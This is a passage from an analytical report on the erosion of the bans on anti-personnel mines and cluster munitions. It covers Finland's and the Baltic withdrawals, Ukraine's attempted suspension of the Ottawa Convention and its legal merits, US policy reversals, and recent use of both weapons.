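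The Finnish evidence is hard to judge, partly because the committee read a classified assessment by the Defence Forces that outsiders cannot check. Its witnesses were officials, officers, defence companies and the head of a foreign-policy institute, and none came from a mine-clearance charity. The Finnish Government (2025) reported that several respondents to the public consultation had criticised the secrecy. SaferGlobe (2025), a Finnish peace and security group, told parliament that it had asked its international contacts what anti-personnel mines added to other weapons and got no clear answer.

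Serving officers have tended to claim less than the committee, which called the mines a "strategic" tool that could decide critical situations. Colonel Riku Mikkonen called them "one addition to our system", as quoted in Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Defence Forces initiate anti-personnel landmine procurement and training*. In Rabechault's report, the lieutenant teaching the conscripts said the army was still working out how to use them most effectively.

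The Baltic states have made less of a military case in public, apart from the arguments in their notices of withdrawal. Droege and Brehm cite the commander of the Latvian forces, speaking in January 2024, and his Estonian counterpart, speaking that December, in support of the view that anti-personnel mines have little military use. They do not quote either commander, so it is unclear exactly what the two claimed. If the description is fair, the Estonian commander was sceptical only three months before his defence minister recommended leaving the ban.

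### Evidence from earlier wars

Blagden reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines played a major part in the outcome. In his best-known example, the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq laid an estimated nine million mines in Kuwait. American planners expected one division to need 18 hours to break through, but it took two hours. Coalition forces drove round most of the other minefields. Iraq's mines around Baghdad in 2003 also delayed the invaders by only hours, according to the ICRC's *Measured in decades* (2026).

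Mines have also killed many of the soldiers they were supposed to protect. Australian troops laid an 11-kilometre barrier minefield in South Vietnam and later had to lift it. Between 1967 and 1971, the type of mine used there killed 55 Australians and wounded about 250, according to *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (Tollefsen and Evans, 2025). That was about a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war. In Korea, some patrols became afraid to use the safe lanes through their own minefields, which made their positions less secure.

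The Red Cross committee decided in 1994 to support a ban, two years before it published Blagden's study. Blagden used only open sources and acknowledged that military historians had barely examined what anti-personnel mines add to anti-vehicle mines. Still, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries endorsed his conclusions, so the study is more than campaign material.

The larger problem is judging mines by whether they decided wars. Finland wants them to delay an attacker, and Blagden himself accepted that minefields cause delay. Showing that mines never decided a war doesn't settle whether a few extra hours would matter to a small country waiting for reinforcements.

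Iraq is also an imperfect guide, because Ukraine attacked without air superiority and could not go round the Russian defences in the same way. In 1994, the Institute for Defense Analyses concluded in a study for the Pentagon that anti-personnel mines would be highly useful only if attackers got close, left their vehicles and fought on foot, separately from their armour. The institute doubted that future wars would look like this. Parts of the war in Ukraine do, which is probably the best reason to reconsider the old verdict.

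### What drones changed

Tollefsen and Evans, who head units at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argue that drones and sensors have made anti-personnel mines obsolete. Defenders can now watch ground that used to be hidden and strike whatever enters it. They can also move drones as the battle moves, while mines stay where they were laid.

But drones also make minefields more effective. They provide the constant watch that Rhodesia's minefields lacked, and they can direct fire at a vehicle as soon as it stops. Precision weapons threaten the specialised vehicles that clear lanes, and RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* describes these vehicles as "exceedingly vulnerable". Russian troops have also used drones to lay more mines, according to The Guardian's *Ukraine's slow progress piles pressure on west* (2023). This could let a defender close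 a lane again without sending anyone into it. Watling and Reynolds suggested that software could help attackers by finding mines in drone images and mapping minefields faster.

All this probably raised the value of minefields in general. The effect on anti-personnel mines is less clear, because a drone that can see an engineer lifting mines can often attack him directly.

Tollefsen and Evans also examined Russian Defence Ministry and Norwegian defence research covering the first 1,000 days of the full-scale war and found no significant sign that anti-personnel mines had brought a measurable advantage. But they acknowledge that reports seldom separate anti-personnel from anti-vehicle mines, which makes it hard to tell whether anti-personnel mines achieved little or their effects weren't counted. The same gap in the reports undermines the Finnish committee's confidence.

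Their argument about cost is less convincing. They compare an American artillery shell that scatters mines, worth about $13,500 in 2025 money, with a commercial surveillance system at about $2,000. A simple mine laid by hand is far cheaper than such a shell. Blagden priced one at $3 in the 1990s and put the cost of clearing it at $200 to $1,000.

### Cluster shells and their duds

Cluster munitions have better numbers behind them, which James Saint, an Australian artillery captain, collected in *The Case for Cluster Munitions*. An American study from Vietnam found that killing one enemy soldier took 1.7 cluster shells, compared with 13.6 ordinary shells. In a separate test, a cluster shell had a 31.9% chance of causing a casualty, compared with 7.9% for an ordinary shell.

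The advantage of cluster shells comes mostly from the area they cover. One common type releases 88 submunitions over one to three hectares, each lethal within about 10 metres. Their lethal areas add up to about 2.8 hectares before any overlap. An ordinary shell kills everyone within 20 to 30 metres, an area of 0.13 to 0.28 hectares. The comparison is rough because the two radii measure slightly different things, but it shows why cluster shells suit scattered infantry and why an army short of ammunition would want them.

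Both kill figures come from the US Army's own weapons-development centre, and Saint notes that few unclassified comparisons exist. He gives no separate figure for soldiers in trenches. Singh notes in *US Cluster Munitions for Ukraine* that American cluster shells were nevertheless expected to help against Russian fortifications. When the first ones arrived in July 2023, Watling predicted a "modest" effect that would make Ukrainian artillery "a little more lethal", according to The New York Times' *U.S. Cluster Munitions Arrive in Ukraine, but Impact on Battlefield Remains Unclear* (2023). He expected the bigger benefit later in the year, from Ukraine having more ammunition.

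The harm to civilians depends heavily on the dud rate, the share of submunitions that fail to explode. Estimates of this rate differ by more than a factor of ten. The last column below applies each estimate to 1,000 shells carrying 88 submunitions each.

| Estimate | Dud rate | Left unexploded |
|---|---|---|
| US shells for Ukraine, as promised | Below 2.35% | Up to about 2,070 |
| Manufacturers | 2–5% | 1,760–4,400 |
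| Clearance teams in Lebanon after 2006 | About 10% | About 8,800 |
| Mine-clearance specialists generally | 10–30% | 8,800–26,400 |
| Russian munitions, as reported | 40% | About 35,200 |

The American and Russian rates come from a commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Saint gives the manufacturers' and specialists' rates. Hiznay, of Human Rights Watch, gives the Lebanese rate in *Statement on Emerging Challenges to the Convention on Cluster Munitions intersessional meeting* and adds that a quarter of the submunitions with self-destruct devices in Lebanon did not work as intended. This is a problem for Saint's proposal that the treaty drop its limits on the number and weight of submunitions and instead set stricter standards for self-destruct devices.

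Saint, an advocate of the weapon, proposes that armies should not use a shell that is more likely than not to leave a dud. He adds up the failure rates of all the submunitions in a shell and sets the limit at 50%. Even at the promised rate of 2.35% each, 88 submunitions add up to about 207%, so these shells would fail his test.

Armies also have a lawful substitute for cluster munitions against some targets. One American rocket warhead scatters tungsten balls over about 400 by 200 metres and leaves no unexploded submunitions. Saint considers it less useful against armoured vehicles. Hiznay found little sign that Lithuania or its neighbours had significant stocks of cluster munitions or the training to use them. He also points out that Ukraine was free to use cluster munitions in 2022 and Russia invaded anyway.

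### The weapon, the threat and the price

A government that reconsiders a ban may be reacting to a better weapon, a greater threat or a smaller political penalty for having the weapon. Let *v* be the advantage the weapon would bring in a war, *p* the chance of such a war, and *s* the political damage from being seen to hold the weapon. The government has a reason to leave the ban once *p* × *v* is greater than *s*. If it raises its estimate of the chance of war from 1% to 10%, the expected benefit grows tenfold even though the weapon is the same.

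Finland fits this pattern closely. Its army never thought anti-personnel mines had lost their value and advised against giving them up. In 2003, a government working group concluded that the mines would matter less if Finland stopped planning for a large-scale attack. In 2012, the year Finland joined the treaty, the government called the threat of such an attack small. By 2024 it wanted the country to be ready for large-scale war lasting years. Yet the Finnish committee expected the mines to have much the same military role as before the ban, and Tollefsen and Evans found their design had barely changed since the 1980s.

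The penalty for abandoning the bans seems to have fallen as well, although this is harder to prove. Hiznay reports that Lithuania privately told campaigners that it left the cluster munition treaty partly because some allies had shown understanding behind closed doors. The five states leaving the mine ban described similar tacit support. The Finnish committee still warned that making mines could damage companies' reputations and their other sales abroad, so it wanted the Defence Forces to take the lead.

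So perceived military value rose, mainly because war seemed more likely, but the demonstrated value of anti-personnel mines did not clearly change. Secret assessments could contain better evidence, but the public record doesn't support the claim that the war in Ukraine proved the mines' military value.

This makes the bans look less durable, because members left without waiting for proof that the weapons had regained military value. Tollefsen and Evans list the mines' limited usefulness among the reasons for the 1997 ban. That argument made the treaty easier to join, but it tied support for the ban to a military judgment that a frightened government could reverse. More studies showing that mines work badly may not bring the five states back, since they also wanted attackers to have to plan for mines.

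## What happened when a member state went to war?

The five states that left the Ottawa Convention did so in peacetime. Ukraine could not leave while it was at war, because a withdrawal made during a war takes effect only when the war ends. It acquired and used anti-personnel mines while still a member, and in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty. The other members decided that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they imposed no penalty.

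### Ukraine's Soviet mines

Ukraine became a member of the Ottawa Convention on 1 June 2006 with millions of mines left over from the Soviet Union. Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, trace these stocks in *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Articles of War, 2025). Ukraine reported 6.4 million mines in 2006 and still had 5.9 million in 2013. The treaty gave it four years, until 1 June 2010, to destroy them, so it was in violation almost four years before Russia first attacked it.

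War does not explain that failure. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) reports that Greece missed its own deadline in March 2008 and still has mines, although it made significant progress in 2025 by sending stocks to Croatia for destruction.

Ukraine destroyed its mines faster after Russia seized Crimea and began backing armed groups in the east in 2014. Its reported stock fell from 5.6 million in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020. Zavorotko and Plotnikov write that no other member has ever reduced its stocks during an armed conflict. If so, this is some of the best evidence for the treaty, because a country under attack gave up more than two million mines. But the front barely moved in those years and Ukraine still had millions of mines, so giving them up may have seemed a small sacrifice at the time.

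Ukraine also warned the UN in 2016 and 2018 that members had no answer to an attack by a state outside the treaty. The two lawyers say it received neither support nor recognition of the problem. After the full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine reported that it would destroy its remaining mines only after the fighting ended and it regained its internationally recognised borders.

### The evidence of use

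The earliest serious allegation dates from 2022 and concerns PFM mines, small plastic mines that aircraft and rockets scatter over the ground. Ukraine publicly promised in 2023 to investigate, but according to Human Rights Watch it had reported no findings by June 2026.

The evidence became stronger from 2024. In November and December of that year, the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines, which the Ukrainian government appeared to welcome. News reports in early 2025 showed Ukrainian soldiers handling the mines. Accepting them was itself a breach, because members may not acquire the weapon. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) described Ukraine as in "serious violation" for both acquisition and use. UN News (2025) reported signs that Ukraine had also laid mines by drone.

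Much of the public evidence comes from Ukrainian military units' own social media accounts. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines found information there suggesting that companies and individuals in Ukraine were making anti-personnel mines. A unit's post is fairly good evidence that the unit had the weapon, but it gives little idea of how many mines the army has laid, and researchers still describe the scale as unclear.

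Monitoring groups have become more certain that Ukraine used mines. Landmine Monitor 2025 reported "increasing indications" of use. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch still wrote that the actions would be clear violations "if confirmed". Landmine Monitor 2026, published that November, found that Ukraine had been using mines, according to ABC News. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* describes Ukraine's use, production and stockpiling as the most serious violations in the treaty's history. It adds that Russia, which is not a member, has used mines on a far greater scale.

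Zavorotko and Plotnikov wrote in October 2025 that there was no information about any actual use by Ukraine. That is hard to accept, because the allegation about PFM mines was already three years old and their own government had promised to look into it.

If the evidence is right, Ukraine broke the landmine ban before it tried to suspend it. Human Rights Watch said at the time that Ukraine wanted political cover. A suspension also has practical uses, because a government can then openly order mines in bulk and train soldiers with them.

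### How a withdrawal became a suspension

President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on leaving the treaty on 29 June 2025, two days after the three Baltic states gave notice. The decree used the word "withdrawal", and critics immediately pointed out that a country at war could not withdraw. The foreign ministry then chose suspension. Parliament passed the law on 15 July, with 299 of the 334 members present voting for it and no party opposed. Ukraine notified the UN Secretary-General on 18 July.

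An official note accompanying the bill explained why Ukraine chose to suspend the treaty rather than withdraw from it. Ukraine still shared the treaty's principles and meant to comply again once the military threat was over. Until then, suspension would permit "unlimited use of necessary types of weapons". The note gave no end date, and a threat from Russia could easily outlast a ceasefire, so Ukraine could keep the treaty suspended for years after the fighting stopped.

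Zavorotko and Plotnikov attribute the lack of opposition to experience. Ukrainians had seen Russian minefields stop their army's 2023 offensive and veterans come home without limbs, so the claim that anti-personnel mines don't work "rings hollow" to them. The public evidence from that offensive mostly concerns anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty permits, but voters and members of parliament had little reason to distinguish between the two types.

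The lawyers also answer the humanitarian objection by arguing that Russian troops will fill any land they capture with unrecorded mines, so a Ukrainian minefield that keeps them out may do civilians less harm. This argument is reasonable if anti-personnel mines hold back Russian troops, but the evidence is weakest on that point.

### The case for suspension

Ukraine relies on Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to leave or suspend a treaty when circumstances have changed fundamentally. For the article to apply, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis for the parties' consent, the parties must not have foreseen the change, and the change must radically transform the duties that remain.

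Zavorotko and Plotnikov accept that the outbreak of a war is not enough for a state to stop applying the Ottawa Convention. The United States stopped applying a convention on the loading of merchant ships in 1941 because of the Second World War, but that convention was for peacetime trade, while the drafters of the Ottawa Convention wrote it for war. Ukraine therefore has to show a much larger change than the outbreak of war.

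Ukraine has argued that Russia's massive use of mines gives the attacker an advantage that a treaty member cannot lawfully match. It also cites the failure of the Budapest Memorandum, the 1994 agreement in which Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances when it gave up its Soviet nuclear weapons. It says that Russian leaders have declared that they intend to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. The two lawyers think these arguments deserve a hearing but do not say that they meet the legal test.

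Ukraine's political justification is self-defence. Its foreign ministry called the decision difficult but necessary and described defending the country from Russian aggression as the "overriding priority".

### The case against it

Duncan Hollis, a law professor who also wrote for Articles of War, finds that none of the available grounds works. He points out that changed circumstances fail as a ground because the negotiators clearly foresaw that war would tempt members to leave and wrote the wartime exit rule to stop them. They also did not make a member's duties depend on whether its enemy had joined.

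The dates weaken Ukraine's case too. Russia was already outside the Mine Ban Treaty when Ukraine ratified it in 2005. After Russia broke the assurances in the Budapest Memorandum in 2014, Ukraine remained a member and kept destroying mines for years. The 2022 invasion was a far greater shock, but the treaty's promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines was written for exactly such a case, when a member is fighting for its survival.

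Ukraine's strongest legal point is probably that the exit clause mentions only withdrawal, not suspension. Hollis accepts that the law on suspending treaties is much sparser than the law on leaving them, although he thinks the same objections may apply to both. If suspension were available, a member at war could suspend the treaty and lay mines the next day. The wartime rule would then restrain nobody, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

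Hollis also considers four other grounds:

| Ground | The argument | Hollis's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Breach by the enemy | Russia uses the banned weapon | Russia never joined, and a breach cannot justify suspending protections for people in humanitarian treaties |
| Self-defence | Ukraine has a right to resist invasion | That right settles whether a state may fight, and leaves the rules on how it fights unchanged |
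| Countermeasures | Ukraine may break a duty for a time to make Russia obey the law | Russia has no duties under this treaty, and countermeasures cannot set aside humanitarian protections |
| Necessity | An emergency excuses the breach | "Never under any circumstances" excludes the excuse |

Landmine Monitor researchers took the same view of that phrase at a press conference (UN Geneva, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025). They said the drafters borrowed the wording from the treaty banning chemical weapons, where it already had a settled meaning. One of them called Ukraine's suspension a "fantasy suspension".

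The law seems fairly clearly against Ukraine. Zavorotko and Plotnikov's more practical reply is to ask, as Hollis himself did, who would hold Ukraine responsible and where. No court has the case. The members' annual meeting has no power to judge violations, and Ukraine would be unlikely to respect its opinion after more than ten years in which the members did nothing about Russia's attack. This does little to justify the suspension, but they are right that there is little enforcement.

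### How the other members responded

The members met in Geneva in December 2025, but Ukraine did not attend. According to Abramson, their final report declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", so Ukraine's duties still apply. The report also called on Ukraine to engage further with the other members. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* welcomed the decision because accepting a suspension would have opened a "back door" for governments to drop their obligations in wartime. The decision at least makes it harder for another government to cite Ukraine as a precedent.

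It did not change what Ukraine was doing. In June 2026, almost a year after the notice, Human Rights Watch was still urging the members and their compliance committee to ask Ukraine to investigate the reports and stop any use or production. Ukraine had also not filed its annual report, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the old stock of 3.4 million mines remains, or whether some of it has reached the front.

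Members could also have used funding to put pressure on Ukraine. It received $252.4 million in international funding for mine action in 2024, a third of the world total, and was the largest recipient for the third year running. That was before the suspension but well after the first allegations. Donors had a good reason not to cut the money, since doing so would have hurt the civilians the treaty exists to protect. Many of the same governments were arming Ukraine against an invader that used far more mines, and they probably had little desire to punish Ukraine.

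The wartime exit rule kept Ukraine formally a member and turned what would otherwise have been a lawful withdrawal into a violation, but it could not stop Ukrainian soldiers from getting mines. It could have done that only if Ukraine had feared the consequences of violating the treaty more than it valued the mines, and the reaction since then suggests it had little to fear.

### Thailand accuses Cambodia

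Thailand and Cambodia are the only two members with a recent dispute over mine use. In July 2025, during a conflict over their shared border, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying anti-personnel mines there on several occasions. Cambodia denied the allegations. According to UN Geneva, researchers from the Landmine Monitor called them serious.

Such claims are difficult to judge because the border area is heavily contaminated with old mines. Finding a mine there therefore does not prove that anybody has broken the treaty. Investigators would have to establish when the mine was laid and who laid it. Both governments also had a motive to blame the other. Thailand, which never joined the cluster munition treaty, used cluster munitions in the same conflict.

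The treaty's fact-finding procedure exists for disputes like this one. The accused state can invite a mission itself, without a vote of the members, so Cambodia could use one to clear its name if it is innocent.

In June 2026, Human Rights Watch was still asking the two countries to investigate together, with neutral outsiders where appropriate, and to find out whether anti-personnel mines were in circulation along the border. Landmine Monitor 2026 reported evidence of new use in the border region by "unconfirmed actors", so sixteen months after Thailand's first accusation, independent researchers still could not say who was using mines there.

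Cambodia's denial is also some evidence that the stigma against landmines still influences governments. Unlike Ukraine, which announced that it was putting the ban aside, Cambodia insisted that it had complied. Few countries have suffered more from mines, and Cambodia still depends on foreign help to clear them, so admitting the charge would do it great harm. But an innocent government would also deny the charge, and a guilty one that expected no inspection would lose little by lying.

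### Members fighting smaller wars

Ukraine and Cambodia are exceptions to a fairly good record of compliance with the Ottawa Convention. Human Rights Watch counts only a few known or alleged cases of non-compliance since the treaty took effect in 1999, although it says the problems have grown in recent years.

Many members have fought wars in that time. Armed groups, which are not parties to the treaty, used anti-personnel mines in ten member states in the period that Landmine Monitor 2025 covers, including Colombia, Mali, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The 2026 edition lists the same ten states, and neither edition lists any of their governments as a user. Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania all describe facing an enemy that lays mines as intolerable, but these ten governments face such enemies and have apparently not used mines themselves.

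That is evidence that the ban can survive an enemy's use of the weapon, but it is weaker than it looks because these armies mostly hunt small groups among their own population. The main military purpose of a minefield is to slow a mass attack across a long front, and these armies have much less need to do that, so their governments may be obeying a rule that barely limits them.

### The clean record on cluster munitions

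Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have an even better record, with no reported or alleged use since 2008. Ukraine never joined, so it can use cluster munitions without breaking the treaty or affecting this record.

Cluster munitions were used in northern Mali in May 2026, but researchers could not confirm who used them, according to Handicap International. Mali is a member of the treaty, so if its own forces were responsible, this would be the first recorded use by a member in eighteen years. If a foreign ally dropped them, Mali would have broken the treaty only if it had helped with or asked for the attack.

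Some members of the treaty have fought wars since 2008. Britain and France bombed Libya in 2011 and later fought Islamic State, and Iraq, Somalia and Nigeria have all fought insurgents. Britain and France controlled the air and had plenty of precision weapons, so they lost little by doing without cluster munitions. Cluster munitions are most useful to an army that is short of shells and faces large numbers of infantry. No member has yet been in that position, but Lithuania left the treaty because it feared that it might be.

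The record therefore fits two explanations equally well. The rule may be strong enough to hold in a large war, or members may never have needed the weapon badly enough to break it. The mine ban is the best available guide to which is right. Before 2022, it had a similar record, with few suspected breaches in more than twenty years. Then a member faced a full-scale invasion, and evidence of violations emerged within months.

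Ukraine is only one case, and it still had millions of banned mines when the invasion began. By contrast, no member of the cluster munition treaty has declared any cluster munitions left to destroy, so a member at war would have to buy or make new ones, which would take time and attract attention. But Ukraine also got mines from an ally and from its own workshops, so the lack of a stockpile would probably delay a determined government more than stop it.

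Members may face a smaller test, over transfers, before any of them fights such a war. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey, using private companies from Turkey, the United States and Bulgaria, which is a member. Earlier press reports described a Greek plan to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through the Czech Republic, also a member, but Handicap International could not confirm that any arrived. The organization knows of no member that has made a forbidden transfer since the treaty took effect in 2010.

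The treaty obliges Bulgaria to stop people and companies under its jurisdiction from taking part in such a delivery. Only 33 of the 112 members have passed laws specifically to carry out the ban. Another 42 consider their existing laws sufficient, and the remaining 37 are in neither group.

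## Did the stigma restrain states that never joined?

Supporters of both bans hoped that shame would restrain states outside the treaties. The United States is the best test because it joined neither treaty, so its policy changes cannot be due to a treaty obligation. American forces hardly used either weapon for about twenty years after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but they also rarely fought an enemy against which they would have wanted to. Since 2023 Washington has sent both weapons to Ukraine, lifted its main limits on using mines and ordered new cluster munitions. Stigma still seems to affect how American officials present these decisions, but there is little sign that it has prevented any of the decisions.

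### American mine policy since 2014

President Barack Obama brought the United States close to the Ottawa Convention without joining it. In June 2014 his administration announced that it would stop producing or acquiring anti-personnel mines, and in September it ruled out using them anywhere except the Korean Peninsula, according to *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*, published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The administration also promised to destroy any stocks it did not need to defend South Korea and to work towards joining the treaty.

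These limits were presidential policy, so the next president could drop them. In January 2020 Donald Trump's first administration allowed American forces to use "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time, anywhere in the world. It also gave the decision to use them to combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in each region. In May, 107 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Mark Esper to object and ask for an explanation. A hundred days later he had not answered any of their questions, according to the Quaker lobby group FCNL (2020).

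American forces do not appear to have laid any anti-personnel mines under the 2020 policy. According to the Stimson Center, they last used them in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, apart from a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002. So the United States continued not to use mines after it dropped the rule against them. But it was not fighting a large army in those years and had little use for minefields.

In June 2022, after a review of more than a year, Joe Biden restored most of Obama's limits. He also promised not to export anti-personnel mines, except for clearance work or destruction, and not to help anyone outside Korea do what the Ottawa Convention forbids. That promise lasted 29 months, until his administration agreed in November 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which broke the treaty by accepting them. The administration approved a second batch twelve days later. The first transfer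 ended a 32-year pause on American exports, according to an FCNL issue brief (2021, since updated).

Biden made the promise after Russia had invaded, but it became hard to keep once a partner wanted the mines badly enough. He could abandon it without withdrawing from a treaty or giving notice to anyone.

### The memo of 2 December 2025

In a memo published by the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Trump had rescinded Biden's policy. He argued that mines protect troops, push attackers towards ground where American firepower can hit them, and let fewer soldiers with less ammunition slow an enemy. Finland made much the same case. The memo cites no war or study to support these claims and does not mention the Ottawa Convention.

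Interim rules, which took effect immediately, set no geographic limits and let combatant commanders authorise mines "when necessary for mission success in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". Commanders have to inform the defense secretary only afterwards. The armed forces may now destroy only mines that are unsafe or don't work, so the old stocks will stay available.

However, the memo kept some limits. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up feature that deactivates it. Troops must record where they lay mines and take "feasible precautions" to protect civilians. The department may keep ordinary long-lasting mines only to train people in clearing them, and no more than "the minimum number absolutely necessary". The Ottawa Convention uses nearly the same words for the mines its members may keep.

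The memo therefore accepts part of the campaigners' case, that mines which last for decades are unacceptable. But "feasible precautions" is the kind of loose wording that campaigners wanted to replace with a total ban. The memo also relies on mines switching themselves off, but the Stimson Center points out that the American stocks date from 1997 or earlier and that their failure rates are unpredictable and often unknown.

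The memo ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026. No result appears to have been published. On 3 April Human Rights Watch was still asking what American policy was, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), and FCNL's *Understanding Landmines* describes the memo as the policy in force. The delay makes little practical difference, because the interim rules last until Hegseth signs new ones. He had also told the reviewers what he expected, including no geographic limits and authority for commanders, so the main questions were settled before the review began.

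The Washington Post story that revealed the memo, carried in the Daily Herald as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, overstated the change by reporting that Trump had also rescinded the American programme that helps other countries clear mines. The memo names that programme only in the title of the rescinded policy, and directs officials to consult the State Department about the programme's future.

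The mine decision was also part of a wider change. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted in March that Hegseth had replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. It is therefore hard to tell whether the stigma against mines had weakened or the new leadership cared less about such limits in general.

### Mines near Shiraz

During the American war with Iran in March 2026, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published photographs of mines near the city of Shiraz. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that four munitions experts identified them as American anti-vehicle mines from the Gator system, which scatters mines from aircraft. The investigative group Bellingcat traced a video of some of the mines to a village about two kilometres from the reported entrance of an underground missile base.

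The United States very likely used these mines but has not officially confirmed it. It was the only country in the war known to have them. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026), in *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?*, could not rule out that Iran had planted copies, though they thought Iran was unlikely to have access to the real mines. US Central Command declined to say whether it was using the mines, but it had released photographs of F-16 fighters carrying Gator bombs, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026). Nobody has independently confirmed Tasnim's report that the mines killed several people.

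The Ottawa Convention allows anti-vehicle mines, so even a member could have dropped these. But a standard Gator bomb carries 72 anti-vehicle mines and 22 anti-personnel mines, and the published pictures show only the anti-vehicle type. The Aviationist suggests that crews might have removed the anti-personnel mines to reduce harm to civilians. If they did, the stigma was still affecting American operations three months after the memo allowed anti-personnel mines everywhere. Removing them would have made the minefield less effective, because anti-vehicle mines alone are easier to clear by hand.

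There are also more ordinary explanations. Anti-personnel mines do little damage to a truck-mounted missile launcher, the Air Force has tested bombs containing only anti-vehicle mines, and a few photographs cannot show every mine that fell. Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth whether the bombs had included anti-personnel mines.

### From giving cluster munitions away to buying them

Since 2009, Congress has banned most exports of cluster munitions in each year's defence budget. Biden got around the ban with another law that lets a president approve aid that is "vital to the security interests of the United States" if he notifies Congress. Between July 2023 and October 2024 he made at least seven transfers to Ukraine, and his administration never disclosed how many munitions it sent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026).

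The second Trump administration began buying cluster munitions for American forces. On 30 September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract with the Israeli company Tomer for a new artillery shell, without inviting other bids. The first purchase was worth $210 million, and the contract allows up to $829.1 million. The contract became public only in February 2026. The next month five members of Congress asked Hegseth why the department needed the shells and how many of their submunitions fail (Jacobs and Houlahan 2026, *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Cluster Munitions Purchase*).

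Each new shell holds nine submunitions, compared with 88 in the common older type. If one in ten failed, an old shell would leave about nine duds and a new one about one. The new design may partly address the humanitarian criticism, though the department has not published a failure rate. Fewer duds would not remove the danger to civilians during an attack, because the new shell still scatters fragments over a wide area.

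In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the cluster munition treaty. Only Russia joined it in voting no. The resolution passed with 138 votes, 25 of them from states outside the treaty, according to Handicap International. Those 25 votes are some evidence that the stigma influences states outside the treaty, but a government gives up very little by voting for the resolution. Voting no also required little of the United States and changed no law, but it had not done so in the previous ten years.

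The largest known transfer is the Turkish one that the State Department notified Congress about in August 2026. The notice in the Congressional Record (2026) lists 12 launchers, 2,524 rockets and 47,000 artillery shells, and names three Turkish firms, two American firms and one Bulgarian firm. Human Rights Watch also reports 70 ballistic missiles and counts more than 10 million submunitions in total.

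The United States had retired the shells in 1994, along with the guns that fired them. At the 10% failure rate that clearance teams found in Lebanon, firing the whole package would leave about a million duds. The often-quoted $256 million is the weapons' original cost, so it doesn't show what Ukraine would pay. Congress did not object within the 15 days it had, and talks over the sale were continuing in late August, according to Nazli (2026), in *Ankara 'incompetence' exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*.

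### Use by others in 2025 and 2026

Russia and Ukraine used both weapons on the largest scale, but other states outside the treaties also used them. The table separates use that researchers confirmed from claims they could not verify. It draws on the 2026 editions of the campaigners' two annual surveys, as reported by Handicap International, ABC News and The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), and on separate work by Human Rights Watch.

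| User | Weapon and place | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Both weapons, in Ukraine | Confirmed |
| Ukraine | Both weapons, in the war with Russia | Confirmed |
| Myanmar | Both weapons, in its civil war | Confirmed |
| Iran | Cluster munitions, in Israel; anti-personnel mines | Confirmed |
| Thailand | Cluster munitions, in Cambodia, 2025 | Confirmed |
| North Korea | Anti-personnel mines | Confirmed |
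| Hezbollah | Cluster munitions, in northern Israel, 4 and 15 March 2026 | Reported by Human Rights Watch |
| Unknown | Cluster munitions in Mali; mines on the Thai–Cambodian border | Use confirmed, user unknown |
| Israel or the United States | Cluster munitions, in Iran, 2026 | Alleged |
| Israel | Cluster munitions, in Lebanon and Palestine | Alleged |
| Pakistan | Cluster munitions, in Afghanistan | Alleged |
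| Houthi forces | Cluster munitions, in Israel | Alleged |

Human Rights Watch published its finding on Hezbollah in *Lebanon/Israel* (2026), a day after the cluster munition survey. Lebanon belongs to the cluster munition treaty, but Hezbollah, as an armed group, cannot join. Iran's three recorded attacks on Israel killed at least eight people and injured dozens.

Figures from the governments involved need more caution. The head of Cambodia's mine-clearance agency said Thailand had dropped 6 to 7 million submunitions on Cambodia, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). At 88 submunitions per shell, that would take roughly 70,000 to 80,000 shells, which seems a lot for a short border conflict. The survey recorded casualties from cluster munition remnants in Cambodia in 2025 but none from attacks, though it misses many deaths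 and injuries.

Landmine Monitor 2026 recorded 6,929 casualties from mines and unexploded munitions in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020, according to MAG. Myanmar had the most, 1,891, followed by Syria with 1,602. The rise in Syria came largely from people returning home to old minefields after the fighting, so the overall total is a poor measure of how many mines armies laid that year.

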